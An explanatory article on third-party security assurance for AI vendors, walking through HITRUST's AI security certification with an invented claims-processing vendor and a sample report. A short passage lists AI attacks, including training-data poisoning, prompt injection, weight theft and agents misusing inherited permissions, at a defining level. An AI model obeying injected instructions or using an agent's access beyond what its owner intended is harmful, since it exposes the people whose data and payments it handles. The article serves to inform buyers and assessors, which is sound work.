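# Independent assessor-verified reporting for AI security: who verifies, and what executives, regulators and customers are shown

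## What an assessor-verified security report is

An assessor-verified security report is an outside firm's record of what it found when it tested a company's security measures against evidence. The firm is the *assessor*, and the company, which normally pays for the work, is the *assessed organisation*. Anyone who makes a decision based on the report, such as a customer, board, regulator or insurer, is a *relying party*. Security staff call each measure a *control*. For example, a rule that only named engineers may read the training data is a control, and so is the software that enforces the rule.

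The alternative is *self-attestation*, in which the assessed organisation describes its own security and no outsider tests the description.

Outside verification is much older than AI. Its vocabulary comes from product testing, its methods largely from financial audit, and most of its track record from ordinary information security. Schemes specific to AI date only from about 2024, so how much of the older experience applies to AI is often unclear.

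### Who does what

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard, classifies assessments by who performs them. A first party supplies the thing being assessed. A second party, such as a buyer, has an interest in using it. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using it. A consultant who runs internal audits under the vendor's control still counts as a first party, so readers can't tell from an outside name on a document whether the assessment was independent unless they know who controlled the work.

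The *scheme owner* writes the requirements and the rules that assessors follow. ISO/IEC allows a government authority, a trade association or an assessor to fill this role, so the same body can write the requirements and assess whether they are met. ISO writes its own standards but does not certify companies against them. Companies must go to an external body for a certificate, according to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page.

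Assessors also need to be checked. For certification bodies, this is usually done by an accreditation body, which examines their competence and impartiality. UKAS, the British accreditation body, gave the first such accreditation for AI to the certification firm BSI in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). BSI may now issue accredited certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the pilot programme is over and other certifiers can apply.

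The chain of checking ends with the accreditation body. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a US government primer, explain that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the relevant standard, and that staff from similar bodies may assess them as peers.

By contrast, an accounting firm that issues SOC 2 reports (opinions on a service company's controls) chooses another accounting firm to review a sample of its finished work every three years. *The Assurance Gap* describes this arrangement, but its publisher, HITRUST, sells its own competing certification.

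### From a customer's question to a report

Tarnbrook, an invented vendor, sells an AI agent that reads insurance claims, looks up policy records and drafts payment decisions. An insurer wants to buy it. In a questionnaire, the insurer's risk team asks, among other things, who can change the model's training data. Tarnbrook's head of security replies that four engineers can, each with a manager's approval. The head of security believes this is true, but the insurer can't check it, so it asks for outside evidence.

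Tarnbrook now chooses a scheme, collects quotes from assessors and signs with one. Tarnbrook and the assessor agree on the *scope*, meaning the systems, sites and period the report will cover. Tarnbrook proposes covering its live product and main training system from January to June. It leaves out a research cluster where engineers try new models, so the assessor will not test anything there.

Tarnbrook also rents its computers from a cloud provider, which operates some of the controls, including the locks on the data centre. A *carve-out* excludes those controls from the scope, so the insurer must look for the provider's own report. Some schemes instead permit *inheritance*, in which Tarnbrook reuses the provider's verified results in its own assessment.

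The assessor next tests the controls. The clearest rules for this testing come from financial audit and apply to AI only by analogy. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires an auditor to establish two things about a control. The first is design effectiveness, which is whether the control would prevent or catch the problem if competent people with the right authority ran it as prescribed. The second is operating effectiveness, which is whether it actually runs that way.

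A control can have a flawed design even if people follow it, and a well-designed control can fail in operation. Suppose Tarnbrook's approval rule covers people but overlooks an automated account that loads fresh claims into the training data. The design would fail even if every approval were in order, because an attacker could use that account. If instead the rule covers everything, but the manager went on leave in April and engineers approved each other's work, the design is sound but the operation failed.

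An assessor can often judge a control's design in a short visit by following one access request from start to finish. Judging its operation takes longer, and PCAOB notes that tests over a longer period give more evidence. This is why SOC 2 reports come in two types. According to the accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, Type 1 covers design on a single date, and Type 2 covers design and operation over six to 18 months, usually 12.

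PCAOB also ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. In rising order, with Tarnbrook's approval rule as the example:

- **Inquiry.** The assessor asks the manager how approvals work. An auditor may not conclude that a control is effective on this alone.
- **Observation.** The assessor watches the manager handle a request. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on evidence, warns that this covers only the moment of watching, and that people may behave differently with an auditor in the room.
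- **Inspection.** The assessor reads the approval records and access logs for the six months. Originals are better evidence than copies, and records that the assessor obtains directly are better than records that arrive through someone else.
- **Re-performance.** The assessor carries out the control independently, for example by taking the list of accounts with access, matching it against the staff list and the approvals, and comparing the result with the manager's own review.

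How the assessor picks records also affects what the report can conclude about the unread ones. If Tarnbrook approved 140 requests and the assessor reads the 25 that look most suspicious, PCAOB standards do not allow an auditor to project the result onto the other 115. A representative sample would support that projection.

Suppose the assessor finds two approvals missing. A control can count as effective despite some lapses, so the assessor must judge how serious these are and list them in the report. In many certification schemes, Tarnbrook would also file a *corrective action plan*, a recorded commitment to fix what fell short. Depending on the scheme, the scheme owner may review the file before the report is issued, or the assessor may issue the report directly. Tarnbrook receives the report and passes it to the insurer.

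The insurer still has to check what the report leaves out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise buyers of AI services to read the vendor's audit report for gaps that matter to their own use, raise concerns, and track whether the vendor fixes critical findings. A careful insurer would notice that the report does not cover the research cluster. HITRUST says of SOC 2 that a control's absence from a report does not prove the company lacks it, but the reader cannot use the report to confirm that the control exists. So the insurer writes back to ask about the cluster, and for that answer it relies on self-attestation again.

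### What else Tarnbrook could have sent

A vendor can answer a security question with several kinds of evidence, and buyers often treat them as interchangeable.

| Evidence | Who tests the claim | What the relying party receives |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answer | Usually nobody outside the vendor | Replies to that customer's own questions |
| Published self-assessment | Nobody outside the vendor | Replies to a standard set of questions, open to any reader |
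| Machine-checked self-assessment | Software that grades the replies or reads system settings | The replies, with a grade or status |
| Accountant's opinion (an *attestation examination*, as in SOC 2) | An independent accounting firm | A written opinion, with the controls, tests and lapses behind it; no certificate |
| Certificate | An assessor or certification body | A pass decision against a fixed standard, sometimes with a detailed report |
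| Government inspection | Officials of a public agency | An official finding, which may decide whether the vendor can sell at all |

Testers are generally more independent further down the table, but readers do not necessarily learn more. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company runs a system for managing information security, and the company selects its own controls within that system. A detailed accountant's report can give the insurer far more information about Tarnbrook's training data, even without a certificate. KPMG, an audit firm with a stake in the matter, warns that automated compliance platforms may confirm that a control exists without showing that it works. For example, software can confirm that Tarnbrook has switched on an approval step, but it is harder for it to establish whether the manager reads the requests before approving them.

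More independence also costs more. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* describes American practice as matching rigour to risk, because requirements that are too heavy add cost and delay, while those that are too light leave buyers unconvinced. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is generally enough when failure would do little harm, penalties deter false claims, or someone can take a bad product off the market. They were writing about goods in general, and the last condition fits AI security badly because stolen data, such as a set of medical claims, can't be recalled like a faulty product.

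Even the strongest evidence in the table is not a warranty. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give contractual or legal guarantees. In its vocabulary, "verification" also applies only to claims about things that have already happened, so a report on January to June gives no assurance about July.

### Security risks specific to AI

Most of a security report on an AI vendor concerns familiar matters such as passwords, backups and staff access. It may also cover attacks that exist only because the product is an AI system, for which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has published a common terminology. Four of them come up repeatedly:

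- **Poisoned training data:** an attacker plants examples that teach the model to fail, and slides by Vassilev on the agency's website put the share of data needed at only about 0.001%.
- **Prompt injection:** an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a claim form, and the model follows them.
- **Theft of model weights:** a thief who copies the weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its owner, and HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* lists a related threat, model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers.
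- **Misuse of an agent's permissions:** an agent with access to email or payments uses it in ways its owner never intended, a danger that OWASP (2025), a software security community, includes in its top ten for agents and that TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials.

A report may cover all four or none of them, depending on the scheme and the scope.

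Security here means protection against people who would get into a system, alter it, steal from it or use it for their own ends. It covers only part of what the public worries about in AI. If Tarnbrook's agent misreads a doctor's letter and stops payment for urgent treatment, with no attacker involved, that is a safety failure. If it rejects valid claims from one ethnic group more often than from others, that is a fairness failure. Privacy concerns whether Tarnbrook should hold and use claimants' medical notes at all, however well it guards them. A vendor could fail on all of these and still earn a clean security report. The categories overlap, since a stolen claims file breaches both security and privacy, and a prompt injection can make an agent do something unsafe.

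The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate spans these categories. UKAS describes the standard as covering leadership, risk management, operational controls and continual improvement. A certificate shows that an organisation has a working system for governing its AI, but an insurer should not treat it as a test of who can access the training data.

### Why a third party helps, and where it falls short

An outside assessor is useful because the insurer cannot see inside Tarnbrook to check its questionnaire answers, and Tarnbrook can gain a sale by making its security sound better than it is. The assessor can read logs that Tarnbrook would never open to every customer, and has no product to sell to the insurer. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that, for the public, who does the checking matters as much as how it is done.

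The assessor sees only what the vendor makes available. The UK government found that firms may withhold information out of commercial caution, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. Access ranges from the inner workings of a model to documents alone. An assessor with only documents cannot watch a control in use or re-perform it, and auditors ordinarily consider re-performance the strongest test.

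The harder problem is that the vendor usually chooses the assessor and pays the fee. A strict assessor risks losing next year's contract to a more lenient one, and the insurer, who would benefit from strictness, is not the client. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor that Tarnbrook neither owns nor directs is independent in this sense but may still have a reason to please it. Certification rules require impartiality, accreditation bodies can withdraw their approval, and a firm that signs bad reports may lose its reputation. Whether those pressures outweigh the fee is an empirical question, and researchers have run an experiment on the effect of who pays the auditor.

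Assessors' competence is a separate concern, and a large one for AI. In September 2025 the UK government judged the quality of services on the British AI assurance market to be unclear, and found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing skills certifications in the field. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that a consortium has since formed to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assessors in its first year. Professional certification is meant to come later. A British insurer can already check whether a certification body is accredited for AI management systems, but it cannot yet ask an individual assessor for certification from the consortium's scheme.

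## How HITRUST's AI security certification is produced

HITRUST, which owns the scheme, writes the requirements, approves the firms that test against them, certifies those firms' staff, and reviews every completed assessment before it issues a certificate. According to its *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance*, HITRUST had spent 17 years developing this process for ordinary IT security before it turned to AI. The AI certificate dates from 2024, and the current rules are in version 1.2 of HITRUST's assessment handbook (2026).

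### An add-on to an ordinary certificate

A vendor can obtain the AI certificate only by adding AI requirements to one of three ordinary HITRUST assessments. The e1 covers basic security practices, the i1 covers a wider set of leading practices, and the r2, the most demanding, has requirements tailored to the vendor's risks. HITRUST calls the add-on ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it accompanies an r2. If the base assessment fails, HITRUST withholds the AI certificate however good the AI scores are, because the AI model depends on the underlying application, cloud services and data centre.

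In its published answers about the scheme, HITRUST (2024) strongly recommends the AI add-on wherever a system under assessment uses AI, but does not require it. Tarnbrook could therefore hold an ordinary e1 certificate for its claims agent even if no one had tested any AI requirements, so the insurer has to ask for the ai1 or ai2 report by name.

| | ai1 | ai2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base assessment | e1 or i1 | r2 |
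| What the assessor must score | Whether the control is in place | Written policy, written procedure, and whether the control is in place |
| Minimum average across the AI requirements | 83 | 62 |
| Do AI scores count towards the base certificate? | No | Yes |
| Can the vendor carve out a supplier? | Yes | Not from the r2, but sometimes from the AI add-on |
| Validity | One year | Two years, with a check after the first |

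Only providers of AI systems qualify, and only for models they control. Tarnbrook could certify its claims agent even if it rented the computers the agent runs on, but the insurer could not, because it only subscribes to the agent. HITRUST also does not certify any AI use that is illegal where the vendor operates. The certificate covers only security. HITRUST classes fairness, privacy and safety as separate risks and offers a different assessment for AI risk in general.

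### Choosing the scope and the requirements

Tarnbrook starts in HITRUST's online platform, where it selects the AI option, answers three questions about its AI and marks which of its systems contain a model. The answers determine how many AI requirements the platform adds, up to 44. HITRUST considered 13 threats when it developed the requirements. They cover 12 subject areas, including access control, logging, incident management and supplier oversight. HITRUST publishes all 44 in its specification, so a customer can read them before asking for a report.

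Every HITRUST requirement breaks down into elements, and the assessor must address each one. An ordinary requirement on firewalls, for example, asks both that they enforce security policies and that they filter traffic between parts of the network. The AI requirements also specify which parts of the system the assessor must test. According to HITRUST, these can include:

- the model itself and the environment where engineers build it
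- the datasets used to train, test and tune it
- the documents it can look up while answering, and the numerical form in which the system stores them
- the tools it can call, such as agents and plugins

This list covers the insurer's question about who can change the training data. Whether the answer applies to all of Tarnbrook's training data depends on the scope, which Tarnbrook defines. Tarnbrook had wanted to leave out a research cluster. Under HITRUST's rules, any private network directly connected to the product's network must be in scope, so Tarnbrook could exclude the cluster only if firewalls or similar barriers separated the two and no part of the live product ran on the cluster.

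Tarnbrook must state the model's type, name and version number, and the model must have been installed in the live environment for at least 90 days. If HITRUST counts each new version as a new model, a vendor that replaces its model every two months can never certify the model its customers are using.

### Scores and the pass mark

HITRUST rates each requirement at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, based on how rigorously the vendor applies the control and how many of the requirement's elements it meets. Where the control varies across the scope, the assessor can average the ratings for each part. If Tarnbrook restricted access fully in three of its four training environments and not at all in the fourth, it would score 75.

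In an r2, the assessed organisation enters the initial scores and the assessor tests them. In an e1 or i1, HITRUST also lets the assessor enter the scores, so the assessor may be validating its own entries. HITRUST's review is then the only outside check on them.

The pass marks are 83 for an ai1 and 62 for an ai2, which are nearly the same share of the available points for a vendor that skips the ai2's optional levels. An ai1 assessment scores only whether a control is in place, so a fully implemented control earns 100. An ai2 assessment also scores policy and procedure, and has two optional levels, measurement (whether the vendor measures how well the control works) and management (whether it acts on the measurements). HITRUST's scoring rubric assigns 15 points to policy, 20 to procedure, 40 to implementation, 10 to measurement and 15 to management. A vendor that skips the optional levels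 can therefore score at most 75, and 62 is about 83% of 75.

Both marks are averages, so high scores on some requirements can offset complete failures on others. Suppose all 44 AI requirements apply to Tarnbrook under ai1. If it scores 100 on 37 of them and zero on the other seven, it averages 84.1 and passes. With an eighth zero, it averages 81.8 and fails. For the AI certificate, HITRUST requires a passing average and a successful base assessment, but no minimum score on any single requirement. Tarnbrook could have no control over access to its training data and still earn the certificate if it scored well enough elsewhere.

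Under ai2, a vendor that skips the optional levels can also score zero on seven AI requirements and still reach the required AI average. A vendor with full marks on all five levels elsewhere could score zero on 16 and still reach it. But each subject area of the r2 must also average at least 62, and AI requirements count towards that figure. Several AI failures in access control could therefore bring the access-control average below 62, and the vendor would get neither certificate. The ai1 has no such check, because the subject-area averages in an e1 or i1 exclude the AI requirements.

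A requirement that does not apply is left out of the calculation, so a vendor could raise its score by having a failed requirement marked as not applicable. The version of Tarnbrook with eight zeros fails at 81.8. If it persuaded the assessor that one of the eight did not apply, it would have 36 full scores out of 43, an average of 83.7, and would pass without having fixed anything. HITRUST requires a written reason for each such claim and reviews each one. A reason such as "this never happened during the period" does not count. Version 1.2 of the handbook also adds a list of core requirements that vendors should never mark as not applicable.

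Under e1 and i1 rules, whose logic the ai1 follows, HITRUST treats each of the seven zeros according to the average score of its group of related requirements. If the average is below 80, the vendor must file a corrective action plan. At 80 or above, the shortfall counts as a "gap", which needs no plan. A vendor can therefore avoid a plan for a zero only if the group has at least five requirements, and in a group of exactly five, the other four must have perfect scores.

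The plan must name an action, an owner and a completion date. If a requirement scored 62 or more, the vendor may instead document a risk analysis and accept the risk, but a score of zero doesn't qualify. The work can be listed as "not started", so HITRUST could issue Tarnbrook's certificate with all seven gaps still open. ai1 has no scheduled check on the plans during the year the certificate is valid.

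### Who may assess, and who pays

HITRUST vets an assessor firm's policies and its staff's backgrounds before approving it. The firm must employ at least five people who have passed HITRUST's practitioner exam and two who hold its additional quality-review qualification. Practitioners must work at least half the hours on each assessment. A quality reviewer with no other role in the assessment must check the file before it goes to HITRUST.

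These quotas measure knowledge of HITRUST's own framework, so a firm could meet all of them without a machine-learning specialist on the team. The handbook has an appendix on expected AI expertise, which HITRUST says assessors "should" follow. HITRUST tells companies to do their own checks before hiring an assessor, and it does not guarantee that any firm will succeed on a given job. The obvious question for a buyer of ai1 or ai2 work is who on the team has tested a model before.

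The independence rules require the assessor firm to be a separate legal entity from the company it assesses. The company's managers may not restrict testing the assessor considers necessary. Anyone who helped implement or operate the controls in the previous 12 months may not work on the assessment.

That last rule applies to individuals, so one team from a firm may build Tarnbrook's access controls while a separate team, under a different partner, assesses them. HITRUST also lets the assessing staff sell Tarnbrook a readiness assessment (a rehearsal that finds gaps before the real assessment), a policy review or a test break-in, as long as they do not fix what they find. These limits keep people from assessing controls they built. They do less to reduce financial pressure, because a firm that stands to lose consulting fees as well as an assessment fee has more reason to avoid disappointing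 the client.

The assessed organisation pays for all of this, and also buys "report credits" from HITRUST for the base assessment and, before submission, for the AI add-on. HITRUST, the central reviewer, therefore earns money from the company whose file it reviews. But Tarnbrook cannot change the reviewer without leaving HITRUST, whereas it can replace a strict assessor with a lenient one and stay in the scheme.

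### The assessor's testing

The assessor must complete all testing within a 90-day window. A control must have run for 90 days before the assessor can count it as in place, and policies and procedures must have existed for 60. If the assessor finds in week two that Tarnbrook has no approval rule for training data, Tarnbrook cannot introduce one and get credit for it in week ten. It can, however, write a missing policy in the first 30 days of the window, so that the policy has existed for 60 days by the time the window closes. This helps in an ai2, where written policies earn points.

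HITRUST requires the assessor to back up any interview with documents, observation, technical tests or samples, and to upload the evidence for each requirement. The assessor does not have to visit the site and can use video calls if the file shows what the assessor did and when.

Under the sampling rules, the assessor must draw each sample from a source that could reveal a failure. If the assessor checked Tarnbrook's access controls by sampling the list of approved requests, it would never find an engineer who gained access without making a request. It must instead sample the list of accounts that have access. For events over time, such as approvals, the records must span at least 90 consecutive days, and the 2026 handbook calls for 180 days' coverage if the records are old.

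The assessor may rely on tests already done by an internal team at Tarnbrook. HITRUST must approve the team, and its members must be separate from the people who run the controls. HITRUST sets no limit on how many requirements the team's results can cover, but the assessor must still take part in walkthroughs of the controls and repeat a portion of the internal tests, including at least 20% of any sample. A company's own staff may therefore have done much of the testing behind a verified score, which makes the score stronger evidence than self-attestation but weaker than a reader might assume from the word "validated".

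Compliance software can now send evidence directly to HITRUST's platform, and version 1.2 sets new conditions for this. The assessor must confirm that the software drew its data from the right system with the right query, or compare the software's output with the original records. The assessor must not adopt the software's conclusion that a requirement is met. These conditions address part of KPMG's concern about automated platforms.

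### Results from suppliers

Tarnbrook can carve out its cloud provider in an e1 or i1, but not normally in an r2. For an r2, it must cover the provider through inheritance, another auditor's report or direct testing. If it can do none of these, it must score the provider's part as non-compliant.

Inheritance works as a weighted average. Suppose the provider handles 60% of a requirement to protect stored training data and has already scored 100 on it in its own HITRUST assessment. Tarnbrook handles the other 40% and scores 50, so the combined score is 80. Tarnbrook must justify the weights it proposes, the provider must approve the request, and the assessor checks the reasoning. Tarnbrook cannot change the provider's score.

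The score depends heavily on the weights. If Tarnbrook attributed 80% of the work to the provider, its score would rise to 90 with no change in anyone's security. HITRUST's table of shared responsibilities caps the weight for each requirement, although the provider can agree to exceed the cap. If an inherited score is low enough to require a corrective action plan, Tarnbrook must file the plan, even when only the provider can fix the problem.

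Version 1.2 also closes a loophole that let a company keep renewing old results by inheriting them from itself. According to HITRUST's list of changes, a company now needs approval to inherit from its own assessment when that assessment is close to expiry, or from any assessment of the same type with an identical scope.

The assessor can also use an accountant's SOC 2 report on the provider instead of testing directly, if the report is no more than a year old and the assessor can match its tests to HITRUST's requirements. HITRUST accepts Type 2 reports but rejects Type 1 reports, which cover only the design of controls, because they lack substantive testing.

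### HITRUST's own review

When testing ends, a Tarnbrook manager signs a *management representation letter*, a formal statement that accompanies the file. The report takes its date from this letter. HITRUST requires the company to answer honestly throughout and to disclose every weakness it knows of, including any that would cost more to fix than the fix is worth. The verified report therefore still relies partly on self-attestation, because an assessor cannot look for a system that nobody has mentioned.

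The assessor then submits the file to HITRUST, which first runs a check-in of automated tests and a quick manual look. HITRUST accepts the file, asks for minor corrections, or returns the whole file to the assessor if it finds many problems.

A HITRUST analyst next selects a sample of requirements based on risk and repeats the assessor's testing on them. For an ai1 or ai2, the analyst also takes a separate sample of AI requirements, so a file cannot pass on its ordinary controls alone. The analyst reads every "not applicable" claim and corrective action plan as well. This testing is narrower than re-performance as the PCAOB defines it, because the analyst normally works from the evidence the assessor uploaded. It can expose a score that the evidence does not support, but is much less likely to expose carefully forged evidence.

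If the problems look widespread, HITRUST escalates the review. The assessor gets up to two rounds of written answers and meetings to show that its scores were justified, and it may not run new tests or bring in new evidence. If it fails, Tarnbrook has three ways forward:

- It can appeal to a board of HITRUST leaders who took no part in the review.
- It can lower the scores, or support them with records from the original period.
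- It can have the whole assessment done again, with the same assessor or a new one.

A second failure ends the attempt unless Tarnbrook has an appeal left and wins it. At every stage, HITRUST checks whether the assessor's work supports the scores, but it does not inspect Tarnbrook directly.

If the problems are confined to the AI requirements, HITRUST may also ask Tarnbrook to remove them and continue with the rest. Tarnbrook then receives its ordinary report and needs a new assessment to get the AI certificate. An insurer that sees only the e1 certificate could not tell whether Tarnbrook dropped the AI requirements or never tried for the ai1.

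HITRUST's 2025 data suggest that this review is more than a formality. HITRUST reports that it returned 14.2% of submissions at check-in and raised about 16 queries per r2 assessment, some of them about "not applicable" claims and scope. It also reports a fall in escalated reviews, which could result from better work by assessors or a more lenient reviewer. These figures are self-reported and cover HITRUST's assessments in general, not AI in particular.

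### The decision and what follows

If the averages reach the pass mark, Tarnbrook gets its certificates. Otherwise it gets a "validated-only" report, which states that it fell short. The two results are separate, so Tarnbrook can earn the base certificate but not the AI one. It has 30 days to review the draft and ask for corrections before it becomes final, though it can no longer change the scope or the scores.

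After a year, the assessor checks an ai2 again by retesting one randomly chosen requirement from each subject area of the r2, plus a sample of the AI requirements. The assessor also reviews the corrective action plans, and HITRUST normally expects work to have started on at least half of them. A vendor whose AI controls have deteriorated can lose the ai2 but keep the r2.

With either certificate, Tarnbrook must tell HITRUST about significant changes to the certified systems and about security incidents. It must report an incident once the incident is confirmed or an investigation has been open for 60 days. HITRUST then has the relevant controls rescored as they stood when they failed. If the scores have dropped since the assessment, HITRUST can suspend the certificate, and if they are now below the certification level, it can revoke it. If HITRUST finds fraud or misrepresentation, it revokes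 the certificate and may expel the company, the assessor or both. The customer is not part of this process, and Tarnbrook can keep showing the insurer a valid certificate during an investigation unless HITRUST suspends it.

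## What one HITRUST report shows to each reader

HITRUST publishes a sample of the report that a company receives when it passes. The sample (HITRUST, 2025) is issued to Chinstrap Penguin Corp., an invented company whose customer website uses AI. It has 19 pages, with some of the results shortened. Chinstrap decides what to release, so a customer may see only the first few pages.

### The letter

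The report opens with a four-page letter in which HITRUST states that Chinstrap has met the ai1 criteria. The letter names one platform (a website called the Portal), two offices and a data centre, and is valid for a year from 12 December 2025. Chinstrap averaged 97.67 on its AI requirements, against a pass mark of 83, but the letter contains no scores and would read the same if the company had barely passed, with zeros on seven requirements.

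The assessor's name does not appear in the letter or anywhere else in the sample, so a customer who wants to check the assessor's record must first ask Chinstrap who it was.

The letter also contains eight self-attested assertions by Chinstrap's management, including that no regulator has contacted the company about failings in the controls under assessment. An insurer deciding whether to sell Chinstrap cyber insurance might care a good deal about that, but nothing in the report indicates that the assessor tested it.

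HITRUST ends the letter with the limits of its assurance. It describes the assessment as one input to a company's management of AI risk, and no substitute for a full programme or for management's own oversight. On the next page of the report, it names three kinds of AI risk that it did not assess:

- ethics, including fairness and bias
- privacy, such as whether people consented to the use of their data in training
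- safety, meaning whether the AI system harms individuals

One of the Portal's applications shows whether people are eligible for benefits. If an AI model there wrongly turned eligible people away, Chinstrap's certificate would be irrelevant to that error.

### The scope, and a supplier who may be missing from it

The scope section describes the Portal's three applications, its database and how administrators log in. In response to required questions about its AI, Chinstrap said that the Portal uses both predictive and generative models, that their design is confidential, and that it used confidential data to train or tune them or to supplement their prompts.

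The sample includes no model names, although HITRUST collects names and version numbers during the assessment. The sample also doesn't show which of the three applications uses AI, or for what. A customer therefore can't check whether the model it uses today is the one the assessor looked at.

The table of outsourced services lists one supplier, Pelican Hosting, which provides a locked cage in its data centre. Chinstrap inherited results from Pelican's own r2. A separate table on the use of others' work lists this inheritance as relevant to every subject area, even though Pelican's staff cannot log in to Chinstrap's systems. That table gives no weights and no date for Pelican's assessment, so a reader can't tell which of Chinstrap's scores depend on Pelican or how old the evidence is. It is still useful, because the assessor would also have to list there any testing by Chinstrap's own staff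 that it relied on, and the table lists none.

The Pelican entry reads "Included". The entry for a carved-out supplier would read "Excluded", and for an AI vendor that supplier could be the company that hosts its model. Suppose Tarnbrook tuned its claims model itself, but another company hosts it and has no HITRUST certificate for AI. HITRUST's handbook allows an ai1 applicant to carve out such a supplier. Under HITRUST's *Carve-out Scoring Details*, every requirement that the supplier fully handles then becomes "not applicable" and is left out of the average. Tarnbrook could therefore hold an AI security certificate even though no one had tested the security of the machines that store its model's weights.

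The insurer could find this out from the scope section, but probably not from the letter alone. In the sample letter, HITRUST states that the assessment covered the platform "and the underlying AI models". If HITRUST used the same wording for Tarnbrook, the insurer would reasonably assume that the assessor had tested the model's hosting too.

### The scores

The full report gives a score for each AI requirement and averages for each subject area and each group of related requirements. HITRUST prints Chinstrap's averages next to those for all ai1 assessments submitted to it. For example, Chinstrap has 87.5 for its information protection programme, against an average of 100, and 100 for configuration management, against an average of 83.33. These figures are illustrative, but the comparison in a real report could show a customer whether a weakness is common among AI vendors. HITRUST does not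 print the number of assessments behind each average, which may be small because the scheme began in 2024.

The sample lists three shortfalls in detail:

| What the requirement covers | Score | Average of its group | Must Chinstrap fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies that explicitly include AI systems | 75 | 75 | Yes, through a corrective action plan |
| Restricted access to the data used to train and tune models | 75 | 95 | No, HITRUST only recommends it |
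| Monthly checks for tampering with models, data and code | 75 | 80 or more | No, HITRUST only recommends it |

All three have the same score, but they are treated differently because a plan is compulsory only when the group averages below 80. The policy requirement's weak score pulls down the average of its group of two, while the access requirement is in a group of ten, where strong scores on the others make up for it. As a result, Chinstrap must update its incident policy but may leave access to its training data as it is. The insurer originally asked Tarnbrook about that access, and weak access control and weak monitoring both give an attacker an opening to poison the data.

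The report does not show how serious the access problem is. A score of 75 means roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of a requirement's elements are in place. This requirement covers approvals, removal of access, periodic reviews and multi-factor login, and a reader can't tell which fell short. A late review would worry most customers less than missing multi-factor login. Even with a score of 100, up to a tenth of the elements can be missing. The report also lists the assessor's methods only in general terms, with re-performance as an option, so a reader can't tell how the assessor tested any particular control.

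HITRUST labels the corrective actions "unvalidated", meaning that they are Chinstrap's stated intentions and readers should not treat them as tested results. The plan for the incident policy is "in progress", but its target date of 1 May 2025 is seven months before the date of the report. This is probably an oversight in the sample, but a customer who sees it in a real report should ask why the plan was already late when HITRUST issued the certificate.

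A reader with the full report can also check the arithmetic. The average of 97.67 is consistent with 43 requirements, 39 scored at 100 and four at 75. Those four would be the two policy requirements and the two in the recommended list. The access group should then average 97.5, but HITRUST prints 95, which implies another shortfall that the sample does not list. The discrepancy is harmless because the report is invented, but a reader with only the letter could not have noticed it.

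### The versions a company can release

HITRUST has traditionally issued the letter in two forms, one with a description of the scope and one without, so that companies can share only the details a reader needs. A company could send either letter or the full report. In September 2026, HITRUST moved sharing to an online platform called Report Center, which added a few more versions.

| Version | What the reader learns | What the reader does not learn |
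|---|---|---|
| Completion letter | That the company completed an assessment | The result, the type of assessment and the scope |
| Report Center dashboard | Type, brief scope, dates, current status and any additional certificates | Carve-outs, scores and plans |
| Letter without scope | That the company passed, the names of the platform and sites, any outside firm that runs a site, and management's assertions | Other suppliers, carve-outs, scores and plans |
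| Letter with scope, or the newer Certification Summary | The above, plus a description of the platform, what each supplier does and any carve-outs | Scores, plans and use of others' work |
| Full report | All of the above, plus scores, plans and further gaps | The assessor's name and the tests behind each score |

The completion letter is the easiest document to misread. HITRUST's sample *Completion Letter* (2026) confirms only that Chinstrap "has completed a HITRUST assessment" and links to the dashboard. A company that fell short of certification would get a completion letter too, so the letter doesn't prove to a customer that the company passed.

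Every company whose draft report came out after 10 September 2026 must share its reports through the platform. According to HITRUST's *Anticipated Questions*, the dashboard is private unless the company opens it to anyone with the link, and even then the company must approve each download of a report. The company can approve the summary for one customer and the full report for another. The assessor has no automatic right to see the finished report.

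Each downloaded copy carries the recipient's name, email address and download date, and the recipient may not share it outside their organisation. HITRUST expects the platform to make recipients more confident that a report is authentic and unaltered. This improves on an emailed PDF, which a dishonest vendor could edit, but it doesn't help a customer who lacks permission to see the scores.

HITRUST also offers a Results Distribution System, which sends results as data into a customer's risk software. According to HITRUST, recipients can see scope, requirements, scores and corrective action plans without searching through a PDF. The assessed company again chooses which reports to share and who receives them. In its terms, HITRUST (2024) warns companies that recipients may have no duty of confidentiality. It also gives no warranty that the information is accurate, because the reports rest on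 documents the company supplied, and caps its liability under those terms at $1,000. The terms bind the company that shares the report and do not settle what a customer could claim, but a customer should not expect HITRUST to pay for its losses if a report is wrong.

### IBM's published letters

IBM has put two HITRUST letters on its website, both for r2 certificates covering ordinary cloud services, not AI. In one, HITRUST (2024) certifies a virtual server product at 20 data centres, from Dallas to Tokyo. Each page of that letter is marked "Confidential", although anyone can download it. Both letters are the version without scope, but they still include the names of the platform and sites. Both also mention a more detailed letter and a full report.

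The 2024 letter states that IBM was not meeting certain controls and had written a plan for them. It does not identify the controls or give their number. The other letter, which covers IBM's SoftLayer subsidiary (HITRUST, 2023), has no such statement. A customer who compared the two could at least learn that one certificate came with known shortfalls and ask IBM about them.

A customer who received Chinstrap's ai1 letter would not get even that hint, because HITRUST does not mention in it that Chinstrap also has an open plan. HITRUST also made yearly progress on the plans a condition of IBM's 2024 certificate, but the ai1 letter has no similar condition.

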